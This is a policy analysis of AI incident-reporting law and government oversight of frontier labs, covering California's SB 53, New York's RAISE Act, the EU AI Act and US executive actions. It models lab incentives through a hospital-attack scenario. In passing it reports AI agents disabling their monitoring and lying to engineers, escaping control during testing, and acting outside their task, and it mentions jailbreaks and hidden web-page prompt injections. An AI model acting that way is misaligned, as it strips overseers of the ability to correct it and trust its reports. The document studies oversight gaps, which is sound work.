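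### Too few experts and too many readers

Qualified people are scarce, and labs employ many of them. When Anthropic gave METR access, a manager at a security company complained that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. AI agents can help with the reading. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach had to delegate much of their analysis to such agents, but judged them less reliable than people.

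Industry funding would let an overseer pay market salaries, which governments usually can't. Thomas also suggests borrowing safety staff from the labs to help write the audit rules. That would supply expertise quickly, but it would make regulatory capture more likely, since the staff would return to the companies they helped regulate. To reduce that risk, they could help design tests but take no part in decisions about their own employer.

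Every new overseer is also another place secrets can leak from. Under the earlier assumption about how reliable people are, letting six evaluators read the attack code would raise the chance of a leak from 3% to about 6%. Giving the code to the coordinator's 15 employees as well would raise the chance to about 13%. The evaluators can avoid most of the added risk by reading the code on the lab's computers and taking no copy, and the coordinator doesn't need the code at all.

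O'Brien and colleagues want legal protection for labs that report, modelled on the 2015 US law on sharing cyber threat information, to ease labs' fear of lawsuits. Researchers who find problems also need protection, because someone who checks whether a model can reveal nuclear secrets might break the law by receiving them.

Under California's SB 813, as Thomas described the bill in April 2026, a state commission would license private organisations to verify AI companies, and verified companies could receive some protection from liability. This gives labs a reason to accept an audit, but it also leaves them with less to lose if their models cause harm. A narrower rule would stop people from using a lab's report against it in court but let them sue over the harm with other evidence. The lab could then report the hospital finding without creating evidence against itself, and it would still be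 liable if it failed to secure the model.

### When the lab says no

Suppose the evaluators ask for March's security tests and the lab refuses. Evaluators who are there by invitation cannot force the lab to hand them over. If their contract allows it, they can publish the refusal, which works only if the lab cares about the embarrassment. They can also leave, but then nobody from outside is monitoring the lab. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

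Participation under SB 813, as Thomas described it, would also be voluntary, so a lab with something to hide could forgo the legal protection and withhold its records. Illinois will go further and legally require audits from 2028. How much this requirement helps will depend on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor can demand records of tests the lab has never mentioned.

Under a system like FINRA's, examiners could treat the refusal itself as a violation and suspend or fine the lab. The lab could appeal to the organisation, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The appeals could take months, and the hospitals would be exposed throughout. The rule should therefore require the lab to warn the software's maker first and contest the penalty afterwards.

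## What do binding laws require, and what do they miss?

A lab must comply with a statute, even though it can turn away an evaluator. California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar one. These laws mainly require disclosure, and most of their duties to report incidents apply only after serious harm. The lab in the hospital case could probably keep its finding to itself without breaching either the Californian or the European duty.

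### The main duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has become a model for other states. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that the law leaves labs to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies then check their claims. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how.

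| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, Article 55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Large developers, defined by resources such as computing power | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| What they must report | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Incidents under California's definition | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law |
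| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office | European AI Office |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None in the act | Through the EU's general whistleblower directive |
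| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, reports that only two of the frameworks it compares lack whistleblower protection, and that the RAISE Act is one of them. Illinois's law, SB 315, adds annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

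California's SB 53 requires any developer of a frontier model to report critical incidents, but the state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with revenue of $400 million could therefore break the reporting rule without risking a fine under the law.

### How the hospital finding escapes

The hospital finding isn't a critical safety incident in California, because the model harmed nobody and didn't deceive its developer.

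The law's definition of catastrophic risk also apparently leaves out cyberattacks that a person carries out with a model's help. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or escaping human control. If a criminal used the lab's model in a cyberattack on hospitals, directed every step and killed 60 patients, the lab could argue that it had nothing to report.

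Other parts of SB 53 might reveal the finding, though slowly. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but a lab that shelves the model never has to publish one.

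The law also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its own commitments there. If the framework says the lab will warn software makers about dangerous flaws within a day, hiding the hospital finding becomes a violation. But the lab could avoid this by writing a vaguer promise, or by changing the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

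The lab also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Saying nothing about the test is safer for the lab than claiming that its models couldn't do such a thing.

### One report's path through California

Suppose that in March 2027, while nobody is testing it for deception, a model used inside a lab switches off part of the system that monitors it, then lies to the engineers who ask why.

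1. **Discovery.** The engineers find out on 1 March, which starts the clock. The lab must decide whether the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, no developer can make that judgement with confidence.
2. **Report.** If the answer is yes, the lab has until 16 March to tell the Office of Emergency Services. It gives the date, its reasons for thinking that the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use.
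3. **Review.** The office must review the report. SB 53 doesn't authorise it to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up, and the lab may choose whether to add what it learns later.
4. **Sharing.** The office or the attorney general may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so they must consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The law gives them no authority to send it to other labs.
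5. **Public summary.** California's public-records law doesn't apply to the report. The office must produce an anonymous summary of incidents every year, starting from 1 January 2027, so this one would probably first appear in early 2028.

A rival lab whose monitoring system had the same weakness might learn about it ten months late, from a summary too general to help. The secrecy is defensible, since a detailed public report could teach an attacker how to disable the system, but the office could describe the weakness privately to other labs.

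Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, which may review their reports but doesn't have to. For example, a hospital that traced an attack to a model could send a report, but it might wait a long time for an answer.

The European system allows somewhat more follow-up. The Code asks labs to update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and to send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, European regulators can also share some information with American ones, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out. (LawAI is the Institute for Law & AI.)

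### Employees who speak up

If managers hide a finding, the state may hear about it only from an employee. The California Legislature therefore barred frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report dangers. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

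This protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. It probably covers the tester in the hospital case, but an engineer on another team who happened to read the test log would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include the hospitals, the software's maker or an outside evaluator. This could matter at OpenAI, where two employees dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs over their contact with evaluators. The company disputes that this was the reason.

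In court, the employee must show that speaking up more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This makes it harder for a lab to invent an excuse afterwards. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the complaints to directors every quarter. Directors accused in a complaint don't get to see it.

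### What the fines are worth

The reporting condition, b + qF > c, shows how much the size of a fine matters. In the earlier example, the benefit of reporting (b) was $2 million, the cost (c) was $10 million, and silence carried a 10% risk (q) of a $5 million loss (F).

Suppose a law does cover the finding and the lab has an annual turnover of $20 billion. The EU's 3% cap allows a fine of up to $600 million. California caps the fine at $1 million, which the lab takes in every 26 minutes. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $60 million in the EU and $100,000 in California. The table adds the $5 million loss to each maximum fine, in millions of dollars.

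| Law | Maximum fine | F | b + qF at 10% detection | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 1 | 6 | 2.6 | Even 100% is too little |
| New York, later violation | 3 | 8 | 2.8 | Even 100% is too little |
| EU | 600 | 605 | 62.5 | Just over 1.3% |

California's fine would be too small to deter silence even if the state caught every unreported incident, because the left side would reach only 8, compared with a cost of 10. The fine applies to each violation, so a lab that hid ten incidents could owe $10 million. But it would also have avoided the cost of ten reports, so it would still have a reason to stay silent.

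The European figure is so large because it is based on the maximum fine. If the lab expected to pay a tenth of that, $60 million, the left side would be 2 + 0.1 × 65 = 8.5, and the lab would stay silent.

The lab may also doubt that the law covers the incident. Let r be the chance that a court would agree that the lab had to report. With the full fine, the condition becomes

2 + 0.1 × (5 + 600r) > 10

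so the lab reports only if r is above 12.5%. A vague definition can therefore cancel out even a $600 million fine. For a lab this size, California needs larger fines, while the EU mainly needs clearer rules.

### What the laws leave out

The public has learned about recent AI incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents broke into and the labs' own announcements. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting laws. California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

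California law imposes no general duty on labs to report near misses, and it isn't clear whether labs must report them in the EU. If a lab stopped an agent seconds before it attacked a hospital, authorities might never find out how the agent had got that far.

In California, a lab must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a foreign government steals the weights in January and uses them in an attack that kills someone in June. The lab has no duty to report the theft as a critical incident until June, when a warning is far less useful. The EU's wording is broader because it includes incidents that a model "directly or indirectly" led to.

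The EU's list of harms covers cyberattacks poorly. LawAI explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so breaking into a company's servers may not count as harm to property. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither document binds a court. LawAI argues that these breaches should include attacks carried out by a model as well as attacks on one.

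**Training and internal use.** SB 53 applies to models that a lab uses only internally, if the incident meets the law's definition. The AI Act generally covers models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it reaches beyond them. If an incident involves both an unreleased model and one on the market, LawAI thinks the report should cover every model that played a significant part. An incident involving only unreleased models might not have to be reported under the Act.

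**Smaller models.** California's duty applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Better training methods may soon produce dangerous models below that threshold. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) raises a related objection to New York's law, arguing that a model's autonomy, its tools and where people use it are better guides to risk. A small model that controls a hospital's computers could do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions.

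Neither California nor the EU requires an independent investigation after an incident or makes labs routinely share the lessons with one another. A regulator may receive a prompt report and still not know why a model misbehaved, and another lab may repeat the mistake.

### How to close the gaps

GovAI recommends seven changes:

- Require reports of near misses.
- Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
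- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to establish which AI agent did what.
- Specify which data labs must preserve.
- Test safe harbours that reward candid, early reports.
- Require labs to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Investigators can't reconstruct an incident if the lab has deleted the logs, so the duty to preserve data should come early. SB 53 already requires labs to keep for five years the full version of any document they redact, but that doesn't cover all the raw records of an incident. LawAI wants California to require labs to preserve evidence of incidents for the same period, and to let the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings.

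LawAI's most useful idea is to base the definition on observable events. A lab would have to report any theft of unreleased weights, any case of a model getting around its developer's controls and any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not anyone suffered harm. The lab wouldn't first have to decide how much catastrophic risk had increased. This definition would raise r in the calculation above.

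Even under a wider definition, a lab could benefit from not looking for incidents. LawAI therefore adds a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. It is easier for an auditor to check whether those procedures exist than to prove that someone concealed a particular incident.

Even these changes might not cover the hospital finding, because no incident took place. LawAI also proposes quarterly risk reports, with an update within 24 hours if a risk substantially exceeds the level last reported. A 24-hour update would be fast enough to help the hospitals, but LawAI's cyber category refers to autonomous attacks, much like California's existing definition. Lawmakers should add to the definition attacks that a model helps a person carry out.

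California may change its law soon. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations on auditing, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a four-person panel responded in November. The panel recommended cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, requiring reports of more kinds of incident and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Legislators can propose bills once they return on 7 December.

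The shorter deadline would help only with incidents the law covers. If the legislature had time for just one of these changes, a wider definition would do more good.

### Should a report protect the lab?

Kolt and colleagues support safe harbours because labs hesitate to disclose information that could increase their legal exposure. A safe harbour lowers c, the cost of reporting. Suppose half the $10 million cost in the example comes from fear of lawsuits. Removing that fear would lower c to $5 million, but the left side is only $2.6 million under California's fine, so the safe harbour alone would not get the lab to report. Adding an auditor who catches 60% of failures to report would raise the left side to $5.6 million, and the lab would report.

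The EU already gives labs a little protection, because under the Code a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that regulators could also treat labs that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and respond with more monitoring and fewer sanctions. Aviation's non-punitive reporting rules offer even more protection.

The main argument against safe harbours is that they may leave victims without compensation. If criminals stole a lab's model because of careless security and used it to attack a hospital, the hospital shouldn't lose its right to compensation because the lab reported the theft. A lab that expected such immunity might also spend less on preventing theft, and it could wait to report one until a journalist called, then still claim protection.

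The narrower protection described earlier avoids much of this problem because it covers the report but not the conduct behind it. A good safe harbour would also require the report to be early and complete. Those limits make safe harbours less attractive to a lab with something serious to hide, so GovAI's proposal to test them first makes sense.

### The case against relying on law

Statutes change slowly. EU lawmakers first wrote the AI Act for systems with a specific purpose. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they added rules for general-purpose models but kept the old definition of a serious incident, and labs and regulators are still working around it. In California, the Department of Technology must suggest yearly updates to three definitions in SB 53 that determine which models and developers the law covers. It doesn't have to do the same for the definition of a critical incident.

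LawAI would let the Office of Emergency Services add reportable events by regulation, without a new statute. That answers much of the objection, but it would give considerable power to an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. An official there has to judge from a short description whether a model's deception was an emergency. The agency can hire people who can make that judgment, and one contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined it. But Singer and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

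A legal duty can also make reports less informative. Once a report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, lawyers will want to write it, and the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires gives them room to leave out detail. The duty can also lead a lab to investigate less. LawAI notes that the quarterly summaries cover only the assessments a lab chooses to make, so a lab that examines its internal risks superficially has less to report. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

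Critics also say that these laws distract developers and favour large companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, complaining that SB 53 made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". That objection is weaker after the break-ins of 2026. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that the group also feared start-ups would go elsewhere, and that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the law could strengthen the largest companies.

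SB 53 addresses much of this objection by exempting models below its computing threshold and applying its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic supported the bill, and OpenAI and Meta reacted favourably after it passed. Their approval suggests that they could afford to comply, but large companies might also welcome rules that burden newcomers.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem because their developers often can't see what users do with them and can't report incidents they don't know about. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The model's developer might learn of such an attack from the news. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which would include companies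 that adapt these models or run them for others. That would catch more incidents but also bring many small companies under the law.

A lab may have to follow several sets of rules at once. If its model broke into a company's computers but hurt nobody, it might have five days to report under the European Code and no duty to report in California or New York. If an incident did meet the definition those two states share, the lab would normally have 15 days to report in California but only 72 hours in New York. A lab can handle different deadlines by writing one report in time for the strictest authority and sending it to all of them, so Senator Ted Cruz exaggerated, at least about deadlines, when he called different rules in each state "cataclysmic". Different definitions cause more trouble, because lawyers in each place have to decide whether the event counts. SB 53 partly addresses the overlap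 by letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict, even if that rule doesn't require a report to California.

### Washington and the courts

Labs have no broad federal duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm, according to an explainer that the broadcaster CNA carried in September 2026. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The hospital finding wouldn't trigger that rule, because it doesn't involve a break-in.

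Members of Congress have proposed several bills. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces it to a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier. Another bill would require labs to report when their models try to evade human oversight, and a Senate proposal would impose a general duty to take reasonable precautions. The federal proposals had yet to become law, according to Tam's autumn survey of the rules.

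Congress could also override the states. After SB 53 passed in 2025, Cruz pledged to revive his effort to stop states from regulating AI. Tam's survey still advises companies to prepare for the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A weak federal law that replaced state laws could therefore leave the public with less information than it gets now.

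No regulator seems to have announced a fine for failing to report an AI incident under any of these laws. California hasn't published a count of the reports it has received, because its first annual summary isn't due before January 2027. Nobody outside the government can tell whether labs are reporting incidents as required or having few that meet the threshold.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by AI agents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state accuses the company of violating consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards. Press accounts don't mention any claim that OpenAI missed an SB 53 deadline.

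According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that it has cooperated with the attorney general and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. If the state's account is right, its lawyers learned the number by investigating the company, and most of those incidents may not have met the threshold for a report.

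## Can a government get the information without a statute?

A government can seek information from labs before its legislature passes an AI law. It can issue an executive order under an older law, sign an agreement with a lab, add a condition to a contract, or demand reports and hint at consequences for labs that refuse. The US government has tried most of these since 2023, and some brought in information quickly. But labs often couldn't tell what they had to report, and a new president could end the arrangements without asking Congress.

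### A duty that lasted 15 months

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of powerful AI systems to report to the Commerce Department. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to hand over their safety test results and report the computing systems that could train such models, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2024). The department also proposed requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models on their servers.

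This duty fit the hospital finding better than California's or the EU's incident rules do, because it applied before anyone was harmed. The order specifically mentioned tests of whether a model could find software flaws and write attacks that exploit them.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, as Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts. A lab that made the hospital finding in December 2024 would probably have had to report it to the government, but by February 2025 the order would no longer have required a report of the same danger.

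### Agreements to test models

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic would each give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The announcement mentioned no duty to report incidents.

A lab can refuse to let the American and British AI safety institutes test its model, because neither institute has the legal power to demand a model or stop a release. In autumn 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In most cases the American testers got past the safeguards they tested, but the institutes didn't publish their results until about four weeks after the model came out.

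Labs cooperate partly because they get free expert help. In 2025 US government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user, and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The voluntary testing had continued under a new US president, after the testers' institute was renamed and Biden's compulsory reports ended, presumably because the labs still found the tests useful.

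In the hospital case, a government tester with access to the model might discover that it can write the attack. But the lab could decline to share a model it had shelved, and access to a model doesn't include the lab's own test logs.

### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration began to want earlier access once models became a serious cybersecurity concern. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked an earlier version of the order, PBS reported, and signed a revised one on 2 June without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructs agencies to design a voluntary procedure with four steps:

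1. A lab asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
3. If the model qualifies, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The lab and the government choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

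The order requires the government to protect the lab's confidential information and guard against leaks by its own staff. It also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray agrees that the scheme is "voluntary in form" but describes it as this administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

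A separate part of the order creates a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA. It is supposed to confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent and coordinate how patches are distributed. In the hospital case, if the lab reported the flaw, the clearinghouse could check it and help get a fix to the hospitals. O'Brien and colleagues had proposed a coordinator with a wider job, including warning defenders about what a model can do.

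In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center doubts that the administration can oversee AI risks after cutting the agencies that would do the work. The White House also left CISA out of the task force it created in October. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) said the omission could make it harder to work with the operators of critical infrastructure.

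### Did voluntary testing become compulsory?

SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises a June essay by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan. Ball called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". He pointed out that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's latest model and that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of users at the government's request.

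Other accounts of the Anthropic case describe a narrower order with a different legal basis. Regan reports in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* that the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its most advanced models. The American Conservative attributes the action to export-control directives from the State Department. The June order didn't authorise a licence, but it didn't remove the government's existing powers under other laws. A lab could reasonably agree to a voluntary test because it feared an export restriction.

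Neither case shows that the government punished a lab for refusing a test. Ball's complaint about unknown criteria is stronger. The order specifies who decides whether a model is covered, but not what a lab must show to satisfy the government. The threshold is classified, although officials may share their assessments with developers.

This uncertainty can discourage labs from reporting dangers. Suppose the lab in the earlier example thinks there is a 1% chance that reporting the hospital finding would lead the government to request a delay, and that the delay would cost it $1 billion in sales. That adds $10 million to the expected cost of reporting, doubling it to $20 million. The lab would have more reason to report if officials had promised not to delay a model just because its developer reported a danger.

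Ball accepts that the catastrophic risks are real. He proposes that the government certify private auditors to check each lab against its own published safety framework, and stop trying to approve individual models, because models change too quickly for fixed thresholds. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, asks who would take a job auditing a lab when the labs pay so much for the same skills. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which would benefit from fewer restrictions on releases, though he stressed that the views were his own.

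He warned that the government's approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months". Four months later, the industry did not appear to be broken, since Anthropic was preparing to go public.

### From a promise to a demand

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The one-page document commits the companies to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour and to have an internal team check that the controls work. It also provides for outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but the commitments are voluntary.

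On 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Days later Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had taken unintended actions, including submitting visa applications on a live government website. The Force responded that AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm, and warned that delays would "not be tolerated". It named no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

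The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. It asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a system for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Two days later Clayton went further, citing the visa applications to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due by 1 February 2027 if the count starts when Trump created the Force, or by 12 February if it starts with the charter, as Stan counts it.

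### Control incidents and near misses

The day after the October meeting, the NSA, CISA and the standards agency NIST published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and those actions compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the lab.

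*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes a control incident, which starts with the AI system itself, from a cybersecurity incident, which is an attack on data or computers. One event can be both. But if an attacker directs the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads, the agent's behaviour doesn't count as a control incident under the practices.

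A "control near miss" is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one. The table applies the definitions to four events, all invented except the visa applications.

| Event | Probable classification |
| --- | --- |
| An agent told to fill in a practice visa form submits the real one | Control incident |
| An agent steals a file because an attacker hid instructions in a web page | Cybersecurity incident only |
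| An agent tries to switch off its monitoring, but lacks permission | Control near miss |
| A model writes an attack on hospital software because a tester asked for it | Neither |

These definitions cover far more than California's reporting duty, which in most cases applies only after harm has occurred. They also give labs a way to share near misses with the three agencies. But they still don't cover the hospital finding.

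Labs should also preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and reconstruct what the agent did. They should find the cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. A lab that took these steps would produce a much more useful report than one that just emailed the government. As Hoefer points out, the lab could also produce strong evidence against itself.

### Who would get legal protection?

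In November the Force turned to incentives. Accounts conflict on which companies it wanted to protect.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, cites an unnamed official's account of a White House meeting. The official said a White House task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take action against companies that suffer cyberattacks in which AI overwhelmed their defences.

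Geller quotes the Force on organisations that until recently "had reasonable protections in place". CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* also describes a meeting on 12 November that covered protection for operators of critical infrastructure. The evidence that the Force wanted to protect victims is therefore stronger, though the Force may have wanted to protect developers too.

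If criminals used the lab's model to attack a hospital, a safe harbour for victims would let the hospital report the attack with less fear of being fined for weak security, but it would not protect the lab. A safe harbour for developers would give the lab a reason to report, though like other safe harbours it could also excuse careless security.

Under either version, the Force can only advise federal agencies. It can't stop a customer or a state from suing, and California sued OpenAI four days after the November meeting. If fear of federal regulators accounts for $1 million of the lab's $10 million cost of reporting in the original example, removing that fear lowers the cost to $9 million, still far above the $2.5 million the lab expected to gain.

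### A warning about cryptography

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that US AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they pose no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies didn't name the affected systems.

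This is the closest real case to the hospital finding, and the companies appear to have handled it well. They told people who could assess the danger, and the public warning left out details that would help an attacker. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then jointly supported the government's advice to move to stronger encryption, according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026).

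However, the discoveries were unusually easy to report. A lab that finds a weakness in someone else's cryptography looks capable, and it needs secure communications as much as anyone. A lab would find it more embarrassing to report that its own agent had escaped. Outsiders also can't tell how long the companies waited to report the discoveries, because the agencies didn't say when they were made.

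### Why a lab might comply

A contract can create a serious penalty without a new statute. Participants in a NIST workshop in May wanted stronger contract terms on reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In its contracts with labs, the government could require them to report control incidents within two days, including those involving unreleased models, and to let officials inspect the logs.

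Suppose the lab in the earlier example earns $200 million a year from government contracts. If the government would certainly cancel them after catching the lab hiding the finding, the penalty for getting caught rises from $5 million to $205 million. Even with a 10% chance of detection, the left side of the condition becomes 2 + 0.1 × 205 = 22.5, which exceeds the original cost of 10. But the government may need the lab's model and keep the contracts anyway. If the lab thinks the chance of cancellation is below 37.5%, it stays silent.

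A contract also sets the definition and deadline in advance, and the parties can take disputes to a court or tribunal. But it wouldn't bind a lab that doesn't sell to the government, and a small contract gives officials little leverage over a lab with billions in other revenue.

Besides using contracts, officials can threaten legal action under existing laws. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, pointed to product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws in an interview that MeriTalk reported. He suggested that outside auditors could report to a lab's board while officials could still verify compliance. The Force's members also include Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission is already investigating AI companies, which makes the Force's requests harder to ignore than a research institute's.

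Labs also face the threat of new laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A lab might respond by reporting incidents voluntarily to show that Congress needn't act, or by hiding an incident that would help the bill pass.

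Publicity puts some pressure on labs, especially when the government criticises one by name. But it mainly works for incidents that someone has already discovered. If Anthropic had never disclosed the visa applications, the Force might have had nothing to criticise.

### What a demand leaves undefined

The Force told labs to report incidents immediately, but didn't specify in its warning when the reporting period starts. A lab could count from the moment an agent acts, from the first alert or from the day engineers understand what happened. An agent may run for weeks before anyone notices, so the resulting deadlines could be weeks apart.

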